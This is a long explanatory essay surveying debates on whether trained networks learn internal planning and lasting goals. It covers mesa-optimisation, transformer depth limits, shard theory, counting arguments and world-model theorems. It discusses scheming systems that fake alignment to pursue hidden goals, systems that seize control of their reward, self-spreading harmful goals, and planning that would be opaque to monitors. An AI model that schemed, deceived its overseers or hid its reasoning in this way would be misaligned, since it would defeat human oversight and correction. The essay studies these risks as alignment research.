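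Hubinger later argued against relying on speed in this way. In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, he considered tasks such as classifying a new image using labelled examples supplied with it. A look-up table for such tasks grows with every new problem, while a learning algorithm takes about the same time for each. With enough problems, the fastest solution would contain a learning algorithm, and so a search. A commenter replied that the learning algorithm should be compared with a combination of very good heuristics instead of a giant table, and that using these heuristics would be faster than learning them again for each problem. Hubinger's counterexample was finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped curve, because he doubted that any method is much faster than stepping downhill. Both may be right, since only some problems have good shortcuts.

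Ordinary training doesn't penalize a network for using more time. A network with 50 layers normally runs all 50 on every input, easy or hard, so its depth limits how long it can compute, but it gains nothing by finishing sooner. Within that limit, the only drawback of search is that it takes up layers the network could have used for something else. How much that matters depends on how much the network could still gain from good heuristics, which will differ between a small network and a very large one.

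### Whether training can get there

Gradient descent might not find a search even if a search is the best solution. Hubinger and colleagues call this the problem of reachability. Gradient descent makes small changes that immediately reduce the error, so it can reach a search only if performance more or less keeps improving along the way. But part of a search may be useless on its own. For example, a robot choosing a route needs both a map and a way to compare routes, and neither helps without the other.

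Building the search gradually is one plausible way round this. Predicting one move ahead may already work better than stored estimates alone, and predicting two may be better still, so each stage would be useful before the next one develops.

The design of the network also matters. The paper counts size in favour of learned search, because a larger network can represent more algorithms, including searches. But it also notes that a network short of space has more reason to compress, which is supposed to favour search too, so size could work in either direction. Memory seems to help more clearly, because a network that can save intermediate results can continue a calculation over several steps. Built-in search probably makes learned search less likely, because a network gains less by learning a search if the programmers have already supplied one, as they did with AlphaZero's tree search.

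The paper also suggests that keeping each system to a narrow task should make learned search less likely, because there is less variety for search to exploit. Tasks that involve predicting people might make it more likely. People choose actions by their expected results, so a network that predicts them well may need some machinery for reasoning about such choices, and could reuse it for its own choices. The paper extends this to networks trained on data that humans produced, which would include language models. This is a guess, and a network could also predict a lot of human behaviour from habits it has observed.

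### How much planning fits into one pass

A network also needs enough sequential steps to carry out a search. A transformer sends its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers before it have computed. It can do many calculations in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many can build on one another in one forward pass.

Computer scientists have made this limit precise. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) describes William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal's result that one forward pass of a fixed-depth transformer with limited numerical precision can't solve any problem outside a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve when their width is allowed to grow, within limits, with the length of the input. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that widening the transformer doesn't let it solve problems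 outside TC⁰.

Finding a way through a building appears to lie outside TC⁰. *Let Me Think!* (2025) cites a common conjecture that TC⁰ circuits can't determine whether two points in a set of connections are linked. If that is true, no fixed-depth transformer can determine in a single pass, for buildings of every size, whether an open route leads from the lobby to the library.

That doesn't make it impossible for one particular building. A network could first work out which pairs of rooms are next to each other, then combine these facts to find all pairs within two moves of each other, then four, then eight. Five rounds of doubling cover 32 moves, and no route through 25 rooms needs more than 24. A building with 1,000 rooms would need 10 rounds. A moderately deep network could therefore check for routes in quite large buildings by doing most of the work in parallel. Experiments would have to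 show whether trained language models do anything like this on graph searches.

Other planning problems seem to have no such shortcut. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) give the example of planning in a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of choosing actions whose results may be uncertain. Under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve that problem in general. They conclude that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning within one forward pass.

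To measure the limit in real networks, they define opaque serial depth as the longest chain of basic operations, such as adding two numbers, that a system can perform between outputs that people can read. They calculate upper bounds for Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google. For the largest model, with 27 billion weights, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the length of the text in tokens, so doubling the length adds only 20 operations. At the maximum length, the bound is 11,662, compared with 4,490 for the smallest model.

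A chain of 11,662 operations leaves room for short plans, but it isn't equivalent to a plan with 11,662 moves. Adding up a thousand numbers takes 10 operations in a row, and a layer does several computations of that kind. The bounds also don't show how the models use their depth.

A network can avoid the limit by remembering an answer instead of working it out. A giant look-up table is a shallow circuit, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues had to exclude tables of exponential size from their definition. A network too shallow to plan could therefore still do well in familiar situations.

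Recurrence relaxes the limit because a recurrent network passes its internal activity from one step to the next, so its longest chain of operations grows in proportion to the number of steps rather than to the logarithm of that number. Bush and colleagues found planning in a recurrent Sokoban network, which is consistent with the expectation in the 2019 paper that memory would favour learned search.

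Written reasoning has a similar effect, because a language model reads each token it has written before it produces the next. According to the survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), Zhiyuan Li and colleagues showed that a fixed-depth transformer with T written steps can simulate any Boolean circuit of size T. But very short reasoning is not enough. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that the transformer remains within TC⁰ if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. There are then so few possible chains of reasoning that a wide circuit can check them all at once.

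The same language model, with the same weights, could therefore fail to plan a long route when it has to answer at once but succeed after writing a page of reasoning. Some of the planning is then in text that people can read. Designs that replace the text with internal activity would keep the extra steps but hide them, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues found that the opaque depth then grows with the number of reasoning steps. If a model also had a permanent memory that people couldn't read, the researchers could not bound its opaque depth from its size and the length of the text alone.

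### Optimisation without planning

Training can produce an optimisation procedure that nobody programmed, at least in small experiments. The best-known of these experiments involve transformers that learn from examples in their input.

Suppose a transformer receives the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), followed by a 4 whose partner is missing. The rule is to multiply by 3, so the answer is 12. Each new input follows a different rule. The network can't store an answer for every input, and its weights don't change while it processes one, so it has to infer the rule from the examples.

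One way is to start with a guess W for the multiplier and improve it by gradient descent. The error is L(W) = (1/2k) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)², where k is the number of examples and xᵢ and yᵢ are the two numbers in each pair. With a step size of 0.2, a guess of 0 becomes 1.5, then 2.25, then 2.625, approaching 3. The corresponding predictions for the missing number are 6, 9 and 10.5.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single layer of simplified attention can carry out one such step. Attention is the operation by which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input, and it does so by taking weighted sums. After one step from a guess of 0, gradient descent also predicts a weighted sum. It adds up the examples' answers, each weighted by the product of that example's input and the new one. Here that is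 0.1 × (3 × 1 × 4 + 6 × 2 × 4) = 6, the same prediction as before.

They then trained such layers from small random weights, using inputs of ten numbers and ten examples of each rule. The trained layer performed the same as one step of gradient descent, and its weights matched the ones they had worked out by hand, apart from differences of scale that cancel out. Networks with more layers did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to correct for the curvature of the error. Most of these tests used simplified attention, and the paper says the results probably explain only a limited part of how transformers learn from their input.

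Later work by von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) comes closer to how language models learn. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, they trained transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences. They found that early layers combined neighbouring items into the form that a learning procedure in later layers would need. They concluded that the networks were fitting a small model of each sequence as they read it, and called this procedure a mesa-optimiser. There is some dispute over which procedure such networks learn. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they learn a faster method that uses curvature from the start.

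Neither procedure is outcome-directed planning, because the network adjusts W to fit examples already in its input, whereas a planner compares actions by what they would lead to. Nothing in these experiments depends on the result of giving one answer instead of another. The sequence model predicts what comes next, so it could become part of a world model, but a world model alone doesn't choose actions.

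The simplest of these networks may not even meet the 2019 definition of an optimiser. It takes a single step from a fixed guess to an improved one, without comparing several guesses, and the error that the step reduces need not appear as a number anywhere in the network. The definition fits networks with many layers better.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested the claim about variety in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained transformers on the same kind of problem but limited the number of rules that appeared in training. A network could remember those rules, check how well each fits the examples and blend them accordingly. This is the best possible strategy for the training rules but does badly on new ones. The network could instead learn ridge regression, a general method that also works for rules that weren't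 in the training data.

With up to about 64 rules, the networks behaved as if they had remembered them. As the number rose, they moved towards the general method, crossing a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. More training on the same rules made the networks more like the remembering strategy below that threshold and more like the general method above it, even though remembering would have given a lower training error there. So gradient descent didn't simply pick the solution with the lowest training error, which the model with P, N and f(x) assumes it does.

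The result supports the idea that varied training shifts a network from storing answers towards learning a general procedure. It is weaker evidence that variety produces search. The memory-based strategy is arguably more like search than the general procedure, because it checks every stored rule against the examples, while the general procedure, ridge regression, has an exact formula.

In the same experiments, weight decay, which penalises large weights and so pushes a network towards simpler solutions, lowered the threshold, as expected from the compression argument. Making a small network deeper or wider raised the threshold, perhaps because the network had more room to memorise rules. Nobody yet knows whether a language model is above or below such a threshold. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks and count them. Hubinger and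 colleagues had the same difficulty with N.

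## The case for learned heuristics and goals set by context

Yudkowsky and Hubinger both ask which kind of network would score best and how likely training is to produce it. In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner began instead with how a single reward changes a network's weights. He concluded that trained networks do not, in general, seek reward.

His argument is part of a wider case that a system can perform very well without one general planner pursuing its own aims. The case combines two claims, that there is no such planner and that there are no such aims, but most people who make it argue only for the second.

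### What reward does to the weights

Turner was writing about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly. The most basic of them changes the weights after each trip by the rule

θ ← θ + α R Σₜ ∇ log π(uₜ | xₜ)

Here uₜ is the action the robot took at step t, xₜ is what it observed, and R is the reward for the whole trip. Moving the weights in the direction ∇ log π(uₜ | xₜ) makes that action more likely in that situation. The reward and the step size α determine how far to move them.

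Suppose a robot in the lobby has only two weights, a score for east and a score for west. Both are 0, so each turn has a probability of 50%. The robot turns east and reaches the library. The update direction is then +0.5 for the east score and −0.5 for the west score. With a step size of 0.4 and a reward of 1, the scores become 0.2 and −0.2, and the probability of turning east rises to about 60%. A reward of 2 would have raised it to about 69%, and a reward of 0 would have changed nothing.

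The reward multiplies a change to the weights, and in the simplest set-up it isn't an input to the network. The update rule is the same whatever made the robot turn east. If a stored turn did it, the update strengthens that stored turn. If the robot traced a route on a map, the update can strengthen the map and the tracing. If the robot turned east because it expected a reward for arriving, it would become more likely to act on such expectations.

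Turner first wrote that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. But an update can also create new computations, so he later corrected himself and wrote that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations.

Turner gave the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, its computations are probably about rubbish and bins, so the updates strengthen those computations. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press it. It may even have a reason not to, since pressing the button would gradually train it to press buttons, and less rubbish would reach the bin. That reason assumes the robot plans and cares about rubbish, so Turner was not denying that training could produce planning.

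Turner argued that training for high reward need not produce networks that seek reward, because it selects just as strongly for networks that seek anything that always accompanies reward. If the target is the only red object in the building, a robot that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward. Some theorems show that certain learning methods eventually find the policy with the highest reward, but they assume that the system keeps trying every action in every situation. A real robot that did this would soon damage itself, for example by driving down the stairs.

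*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* makes the more cautious claim that current reinforcement learning does not necessarily produce a system that acts to maximise its reward. The update rule supports that claim, but Turner's prediction that trained systems will not primarily value reward needs further assumptions about which computations come first. Language models have made one of those assumptions doubtful, because they are trained on text about reward long before they are trained with it. Turner acknowledged this in 2025 and said he now considered direct pursuit of reward more likely than he had in 2022, though he still didn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

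### Many influences on one choice

If reward mostly strengthens whatever was useful in a particular situation, long training should leave a network with many separate influences on its behaviour. Turner and Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, called these influences shards, and in 2022 they proposed shard theory, mainly to explain how people acquire their values. A shard is a group of computations that past rewards have built up. It affects the choice of action when the situation activates it.

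A delivery robot might have one shard for reaching the destination and another for charging. One simple way to combine them is to score each plan by Σ aᵢ sᵢ(plan), where aᵢ is how strongly the situation activates shard i and sᵢ is how well the plan suits that shard. Suppose the direct route to the library scores 1 for delivery and 0 for charging, while a detour past the charger scores 0.7 for delivery and 1 for charging. With a full battery, the delivery shard has an activation of 1 and the charging shard 0, so the robot takes the direct route, which scores 1 to the detour's 0.7. With a low battery, the charging shard's activation rises to 0.5 and the detour's score to 1.2, so the robot takes the detour, even though the network's weights are the same on both trips.

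Some shards may be plain reflexes, such as braking when somebody steps into the corridor. Others may use a world model to favour plans that lead to a certain result, as in the example. Shard theory is therefore compatible with outcome-directed planning and with preferences that last for years, but on this theory those preferences need not all serve a single goal. A robot that charges only to make more deliveries would skip the charger on its last trip before being scrapped, whereas one with a charging shard might still stop there.

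That difference is hard to use as a test, because someone can explain almost any behaviour afterwards by proposing another shard. The theory becomes more informative if researchers can find the separate influences inside a network and change one without changing the others. Turner and colleagues later tried this with a network trained on mazes.

### Counting goals

Some arguments that trained systems will have aims of their own start by counting the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes their general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X.

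Joe Carlsmith used such an argument in his report on scheming, which is when an AI system pretends to share its makers' aims so that it can pursue others later. The argument is that nearly any long-term goal could give a system a reason to behave well during training, but a system that behaves well sincerely needs a fairly specific goal. By this reasoning, there are "more" possible schemers than sincere systems, so training should produce a schemer, other things being equal.

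Nora Belrose and Pope replied, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. Their example is a network trained to add using 992 of the 100 million pairs of numbers from 0 to 9,999. The network could add all 992 pairs correctly and give any of the 19,999 possible sums for each of the other pairs, and nearly all of these combinations of answers are wrong almost everywhere. By the same reasoning, the network should fail on new additions, but in practice such networks do generalise.

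Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on their training data and badly on everything else, and found that their weights were close to those of networks that do well on both. In one case, ordinary training produced a network that was right on 98.5% of new examples, while the bad networks near it scored below 53% (guessing would score 50%). So the behaviour that training produces is clearly not a random pick from those that fit the data.

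Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour one. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Counting a die's outcomes by face gives each face a one-in-six chance, but treating every orientation as equally likely predicts that dice will often come to rest on a corner. Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

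That number implies too much certainty, because counting arguments can be repaired. One reader pointed out that simple functions correspond to many more settings of the weights than complicated ones, so counting settings instead of behaviours predicts that a network will learn to add. The earlier argument about solutions that need 20 or 30 particular weights is based on counting settings, so Belrose and Pope's parody doesn't apply to it. Another reader argued that a system already capable of scheming would do well in training with almost any goal, so its good results would be little evidence of which goal it had. The dispute then depends on which goals are simple for a network to represent, and nobody has measured that.

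### Whether a goal is a separate part

Counting goals also assumes that a network has a goal. Carlsmith noted that some analyses describe a schemer as having a "goal-achieving engine" that pursues whatever goal is in a "goal slot". Belrose and Pope use "goal realism" for the view that goals are basic and explain behaviour. They prefer "goal reductionism", the view that a network learns many context-specific responses and that people may find it convenient to describe the resulting behaviour as pursuit of a goal. Belrose later explained that this argument was a fallback for readers who still accept some form of indifference.

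Their first reason is that a general-purpose engine has to keep information that is useless for its current goal. A robot that only delivers to the library gains nothing from knowing the way to the boiler room, so training would not preserve that knowledge. This argument is persuasive for narrow training, but much less so for a robot that receives a different destination every morning.

They also argue that a system's explicit internal objective may be a poor guide to what it does. They imagine a hospital program that asks a language model for N plans for an operation, estimates the chance that each would lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If N is very large, the program will find plans that fool the estimator, such as telling the staff to clean the operating theatre for ever and never operate. It won't start blackmailing the hospital's managers to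 prevent lawsuits.

The hospital program still counts as a planner because it bases its choices on predicted results. A planner can do badly at its stated objective when its predictions are wrong, and a better estimator would presumably fix part of that problem.

Belrose and Pope come closer to denying internal planning. They suggest that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to require. But the argument applies mainly to a single forward pass, and much less to a model that writes out its reasoning.

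### Goals that come from the text

A car's navigation system has a goal slot, the box where the driver types the destination. On one view, a language model's prompt plays a similar role.

A language model first learns to predict text. For each token, the error is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The error is about 1.39 if p is 0.25 and about 0.69 if p is 0.5. The text already exists, so a prediction cannot alter what comes next. Unlike an outcome reward, this training never scores anything that a prediction causes.

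The essay *Simulators*, published in 2022 under the pseudonym janus, argued that a language model trained to predict text is best understood as a simulator. The characters it simulates may have goals, but the model itself does not share them. For example, the same model continues a tenant's letter about a broken boiler with reasons for the landlord to repair it, and continues the landlord's reply with reasons to wait until spring. The weights are the same in both cases, and each letter's aim comes from the text the model was given.

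The simulator view leaves open whether the model plans, although people sometimes take it to mean that the model only matches patterns. To predict a strong chess player's next move, it would help to work out where the moves lead. A simulator could therefore contain a very good planner that it uses for whichever character it is simulating. On this view, the network would still have no lasting goals.

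The simulator view applies best to a model that has only learned to predict. Companies then train their models further to be helpful and to succeed at tasks, which can make the same character appear whatever the prompt says. The model's aims then depend partly on its weights. A simulator theorist can say that further training has made one character very likely, but if that character always wants the same thing, the model begins to look as if it has a lasting goal.

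### Planning for a different goal each time

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* makes the most careful case for distinguishing planning from lasting goals. It gives the example of a rat that has learned to walk three steps to a lever and press it. If the rat starts six steps away, it will probably walk six steps. The essay calls this rat internally coherent because its behaviour in that setting is directed towards one result. A rat that also gets round barriers is behaviourally flexible. The essay predicts that future AI systems will have both properties, since people want assistants that keep working when a piece of code fails or a tool is missing.

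Two well-known stories of AI takeover require more than this. In Hubinger's story, a system develops a long-term goal and behaves well in training to protect it. In a story by Ajeya Cotra, another alignment researcher, human raters have predictable biases. A system that works out what they will reward does better than an honest one, comes to value reward itself, and eventually seizes control of its reward. Both stories assume that the system prefers the same kind of outcome in every context, that this preference extends beyond the current training episode, and that the system makes plans to satisfy it. The essay calls this combination "Consequentialist Planning".

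The main objection is about the order of two phrases. The evidence supports the first of these claims, and the takeover stories need the second:

- For every episode, there is some outcome that the system pursues.
- There is some outcome that the system pursues in every episode.

Every taxi journey has a destination, but it doesn't follow that a taxi driver is trying to reach one particular street all day.

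Goals set by context can be large or long-term. An assistant asked to make sure that someone gets to a meeting next Thursday has a goal that extends well beyond the conversation. It may set reminders, check the trains and suggest an earlier night. In its next conversation, it investigates a scientific question and doesn't care about the meeting. The essay treats such episode-specific preferences as the natural starting assumption, so a claim that the assistant has lasting ones needs a reason. It accepts that the assistant plans internally, often far ahead, and disputes only that its preferences last across conversations.

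A common argument is that lasting preferences would develop anyway, because a system that wants something has a reason to make sure it keeps wanting it. The essay replies that a system can have a reason to do something without doing it. A person who wants money has some reason to rob a badly guarded bank, but usually has better reasons not to. If the assistant wants the meeting to happen only because someone asked for its help, making sure it still wants the meeting after the request has ended would not serve anything it cares about.

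In the discussion that followed, one reader objected that harmlessness is itself a lasting preference about outcomes, since whether an action causes harm depends on what happens later. The author answered that a concept of harm could shape which options the system considers without the system picturing a harmless world and trying to bring it about. In the author's example, a child asks for help with code. The request activates one influence towards fixing the bug and another towards being considerate. Together these influences produce a few replies, and a "planning shard" chooses among them.

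Whether the concept removes harmful options or prevents them from coming up may make little difference to behaviour in the conversation, as the reader thought, but it does make a difference elsewhere. A robot with a filter against harm and a robot that prefers a world with less harm will both avoid running anyone over, but only the second might also leave its route to take the keys from a drunk driver.

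Another reader described how a goal set by context might become permanent. A typo in a prompt could give one copy of a system a harmful goal. That copy could then break into other computers and give the same text to many more copies, with a note on what it had done so far. The weights would store no lasting preference, but the goal would last as long as the text did. This possibility is more serious for systems that keep notes between tasks, because a goal can persist in those notes.

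### Preferences about how things happen

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the brain, accepts that powerful systems will have long-term goals but questions whether they must care about nothing else. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021) distinguishes preferences over future states from other kinds of preference. Someone with a preference over future states judges a course of action by the state of the world after it ends, especially long after. Other preferences can also depend on what happens along the way.

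His example is a customer who pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back, and so on. The customer is wasting his money if he cares only about which pizza he ends up with, but not if he enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen. So calling the swaps a mistake assumes that he cares only about the pizza.

Byrnes then sketched a planner that uses both kinds. It scores each plan on whether there will eventually be lots of paperclips and on whether humans will remain in control, then combines the two scores. Suppose seizing every factory scores 1 for paperclips and 0 for control, while asking for a larger budget scores 0.6 and 0.9. A planner that averages the scores would ask for the budget, by 0.75 to 0.5, even though seizing the factories scores higher on paperclips alone. The word "remain" is important because a planner that scored only whether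 humans end up in control could take power now and give it back later.

Byrnes's system plans and has lasting preferences, so his disagreement with Yudkowsky is narrower than that of people who deny lasting goals. He grants that his planner would make fewer paperclips than one that cared only about paperclips, and he says it is an open question how to teach a system the concept of humans staying in control. One commenter objected that a preference over whole courses of events is still a preference about consequences, and cited work by Turner in which such preferences led to more power-seeking. The distinction leaves room for a capable planner that respects limits, but doesn't make one likely.

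Byrnes is now hard to place in this camp. He has argued that language models get their abilities mainly from imitating people, and in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) he predicted a shift to a very different, brain-like kind of AI, which he expects to get its abilities from reinforcement learning. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he says that, without techniques nobody has yet invented, a superintelligence would lie and steal whenever that benefited it, even though humans and language models behave better. In his comments on that essay, he argues that people learn continually over long periods in a way that language models do not. The *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* describes the training that language models get after learning to predict text, including reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, as a "thin layer" of consequentialism.

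So he largely agrees with the simulator theorists about language models and with Yudkowsky about what will replace them. His forecast for language models depends on outcome rewards continuing to supply little of their ability. If outcome rewards come to supply more of it, his reasoning is less reassuring.

He has also asked whether a mixture of preferences would last. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he imagines an AI that wants people to feel as much pleasure as possible but also wants to follow social norms. It might gradually shift the norms until they permitted whatever produced the most pleasure. But he argues that an AI with foresight could notice the drift and object to it. He concludes that the problem is avoidable in principle but could well happen in practice, because nobody knows how to balance the two preferences.

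### How the other side replies

Yudkowsky asks everyone in this camp how the assistant chooses its plans. If it produces good plans for meetings, science and broken code, he argues, something in it must consistently pick good plans over bad ones, and that can't be a different accident each time. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* agrees, and suggests a standing criterion such as "do the requested task within the rules about harm". This plausibly answers the charge that the assistant must have a favourite outcome. But it also concedes that the assistant has general machinery for finding plans that meet a criterion, which is most of what Yudkowsky meant his premises to establish.

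The reply is a stronger objection to the view that heuristics explain all of a network's behavior, because a network is unlikely to have a stored response when both the request and the obstacles are new.

Conflict between influences is another difficulty for shard theory. Imagine a robot whose charging shard makes it take one step in ten back towards the charger, even when its battery is full. It gains 8 steps for every 10 it takes, so reaching a point 100 steps away takes 125 steps. If the limit is 110, it fails every time. Strict scoring would train the robot to stop letting the charging shard interrupt its trips, and hard tasks should do this most thoroughly because they leave little room for waste.

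But the same pressure for efficiency works against lasting goals. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* argues that a preference unrelated to the present task would compete with the task for the network's resources, so gradient descent should push against it. Efficiency can explain why the parts of a network work together while it delivers a parcel, but not why they would share the same goal when the next job is writing a poem. Hubinger would answer that a schemer avoids the waste because it does every job well for the sake of its hidden goal. The essay responds that the schemer still has to work out each time why doing the job serves that goal and watch for a chance to act on it, while a plain assistant needs no machinery for either.

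Few of these arguments are against internal planning itself. The essay on how much computation inner search takes argues against it directly, at least for tasks where good shortcuts exist, and Belrose and Pope lean the same way when they describe networks as collections of contextual responses. Turner, the simulator theorists, *Two Tales of AI Takeover* and Byrnes all allow that a network might predict where actions lead and choose accordingly. They disagree with Yudkowsky about whose goal the network would be pursuing.

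A system can plan even when its goal comes from a user. If a manager tells it to cut a hospital's costs by a fifth, it may predict that the head nurse will object and schedule the decision for the week she is away. It can do this without any preference of its own, and the next user's request may direct the same ability toward the opposite goal.

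## What success can prove about a system's insides

The arguments so far are about what kind of network is likely to result from training. Another approach is to infer what a system must contain from what it can do, regardless of how it was trained. This would be very useful if it worked, because people can measure what a system achieves even when they can't read its weights.

### A theorem about world models

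The best-known result of this kind comes from Google DeepMind. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a system is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, its choices alone are enough to work out how its surroundings respond to its actions.

The proof assumes a simplified world with a finite number of states. The system always knows which state it is in, has at least two possible actions, and can eventually get from any state to any other. From a given state, each action leads to each next state with a fixed probability. An office building with doors that sometimes stick would qualify, unless a door could lock permanently behind the robot and keep it from getting back.

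The system receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step, or eventually (with no deadline). Longer goals put these in order, as in "eventually reach the lobby, then press the lift button at the next step, then eventually reach the library". They can also include alternatives, any of which is enough. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, so the lobby example has a depth of 3.

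The system can be imperfect, but for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any policy could have, where δ is the permitted failure rate. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this robot must succeed at least 60% of the time.

Let P be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state, and let P̂ be the estimate that an observer works out from the system's choices. Richens and colleagues proved that

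|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The estimate therefore becomes more accurate as the goals get deeper or the system fails less. People often cite an older theorem, by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, to support the claim that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. But as Richens and colleagues point out, a controller that takes the same action in every state could satisfy that theorem. Their own result improves on it because it recovers probabilities that are enough to simulate the world.

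### Betting on a sticky door

The proof works by giving the system bets. Suppose pushing a certain door opens it 70% of the time, and an observer wants to learn this rate from a robot's behaviour. The observer gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can first turn left, then push the door 100 times and have it open at most r times, or it can first turn right, then push the door 100 times and have it open more than r times.

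The robot can't affect how many pushes work. It can only pick the more likely result, and its first turn shows which one it has picked.

If r is 50, more than 50 successes are almost certain, so a good robot turns right. At r = 69 it should still turn right, because the chance of more than 69 successes is about 55%. At r = 70 it should turn left, because the chance of at most 70 successes is about 54%. The observer raises r one step at a time, sees the robot switch at 70, and concludes that the door opens about 70% of the time. Each push adds two sub-goals, one for pushing the door and one for the result, and the initial turn adds another, so a bet on 100 pushes has a depth of 201.

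If δ is 0.5, the robot may pick the less likely side as long as that side is at least half as likely as the other. Its switch could come anywhere from 68 to 72, which still gives the probability to within 0.02. The general formula gives a looser error bound of 0.065 in this case, or 0.046 for a perfect robot. If δ were 0.99, the bound would be 0.46, which is too loose to be useful, but raising the number of pushes to 10,000 would bring it back down to 0.046.

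Repeating this for every action in every state gives a complete world model, though it may leave out rare events. If one push in 1,000 jams the robot's arm, the allowed error after 100 pushes is about 0.003. That is about three times the probability of a jam, so a robot could meet the required standard while treating jams as impossible.

The theorem doesn't apply to systems that need to look only one step ahead. A robot whose goals must all come true immediately after its first action needs to know only which action is most likely to work. It should push a door if pushing opens it 70% of the time and kicking opens it 60% of the time, but it should also push if the figures are 7% and 6%. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of even a perfect one-step system can't be used to put any limits on the probabilities. Their proof uses a world in which every action has the same effects, so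 every choice is equally good, whatever those effects are.

They also tried a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They tested systems that had learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. With 500 steps and goals of depth 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171. With 10,000 steps and depth 600, it was 0.031. Every system failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about competence, but the procedure still worked fairly well.

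However, Richens and colleagues had built these systems with explicit world models, which the procedure had no access to. So the experiment tests whether an observer can recover a model from behaviour. It provides no evidence that a network trained without a model would develop one.

### A model that the system never uses

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper about training language models to simulate the environments AI agents work in, cites the theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models. That is correct if "world model" means information that someone could extract from the agent's behaviour. But the theorem doesn't prove that the agent uses this information to choose its actions.

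A robot could simply store its bets. For the sticky door, it would store "right" for every r from 0 to 69 and "left" for every r from 70 upwards, along with the direction of the door from each room. This robot would bet perfectly, and an observer could work out the 70% from its answers. But it would make no prediction when it bets, because it would have found all its answers during training. The theorem applies equally to this robot and to one that calculates the odds. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that they have proved the existence of a world model encoded in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)".

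Later work shows more clearly how little planning the bets require. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to systems that choose partly at random and can't always tell which state they are in. His version needs δ to be below one half, because a robot that flips a coin wins each bet half the time. That is at least half as good as the best possible result, but we can learn nothing from its choices.

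Suppose the robot's camera is broken and every room looks the same to it. After its first turn, it can move and act at random, because it has no deadline and will eventually push the sticky door 100 times. It might even win the bet without detecting that it has. The goal has depth 201, but Cifuentes observes that the only "reasoning" such a policy needs comes at the first step, when it has to decide which side of the bet is more likely.

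The theorem assumes competence at every goal up to a given depth, including some goals harder than the bets. But the proof uses only the bets, so it can't establish more about a system's insides than success at the bets requires.

### When the surroundings change

In an earlier paper from the same group, *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that a system able to keep doing well across a large enough range of changes to its surroundings must have learned what causes what.

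For example, suppose a red lamp is on whenever a door is locked. The lock might control the lamp, or the lamp's circuit might control the lock. A system that only has to guess whether the door is locked can rely on the lamp in either case. But suppose someone switches the lamp off by hand and tells the system. The door may still be locked if the lock controls the lamp, but it is now unlocked if the lamp controls the lock. A system that guesses correctly after every such change must have information about which one controls the other.

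The proof recovers that information much as the bets do, by mixing different changes in varying proportions and finding the mixture at which the system's best decision switches. If the system makes mistakes, the recovered picture is less accurate and may leave out weak causal links.

This adds to the 2025 theorem because a system can be good at new goals without knowing how things that happen at the same moment influence one another. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed surroundings takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. However, the 2024 proof covers only decisions that don't affect the surroundings, such as a diagnosis from a patient's symptoms, and not a robot's choice of route, although Richens and Everitt expect someone could extend it. The proof also has the same limit as the later theorem, since a system could in principle store the right decision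 for every change.

### Money pumps

Coherence arguments also start from competent behaviour, but their intended conclusions are about what a system values. Yudkowsky relied on them when he predicted that a system trained on enough novel problems would weigh outcomes by their value and probability.

Suppose a purchasing program can own one of three delivery vans. It prefers B to A because B is faster, C to B because C is cheaper to run, and A to C because A holds more. It will pay £10 for any swap it prefers. Starting with A, it pays £10 for B, £10 for C and another £10 to get A back, so it ends up with the same van and £30 less. After 100 rounds it has lost £3,000, which it could have kept by never swapping.

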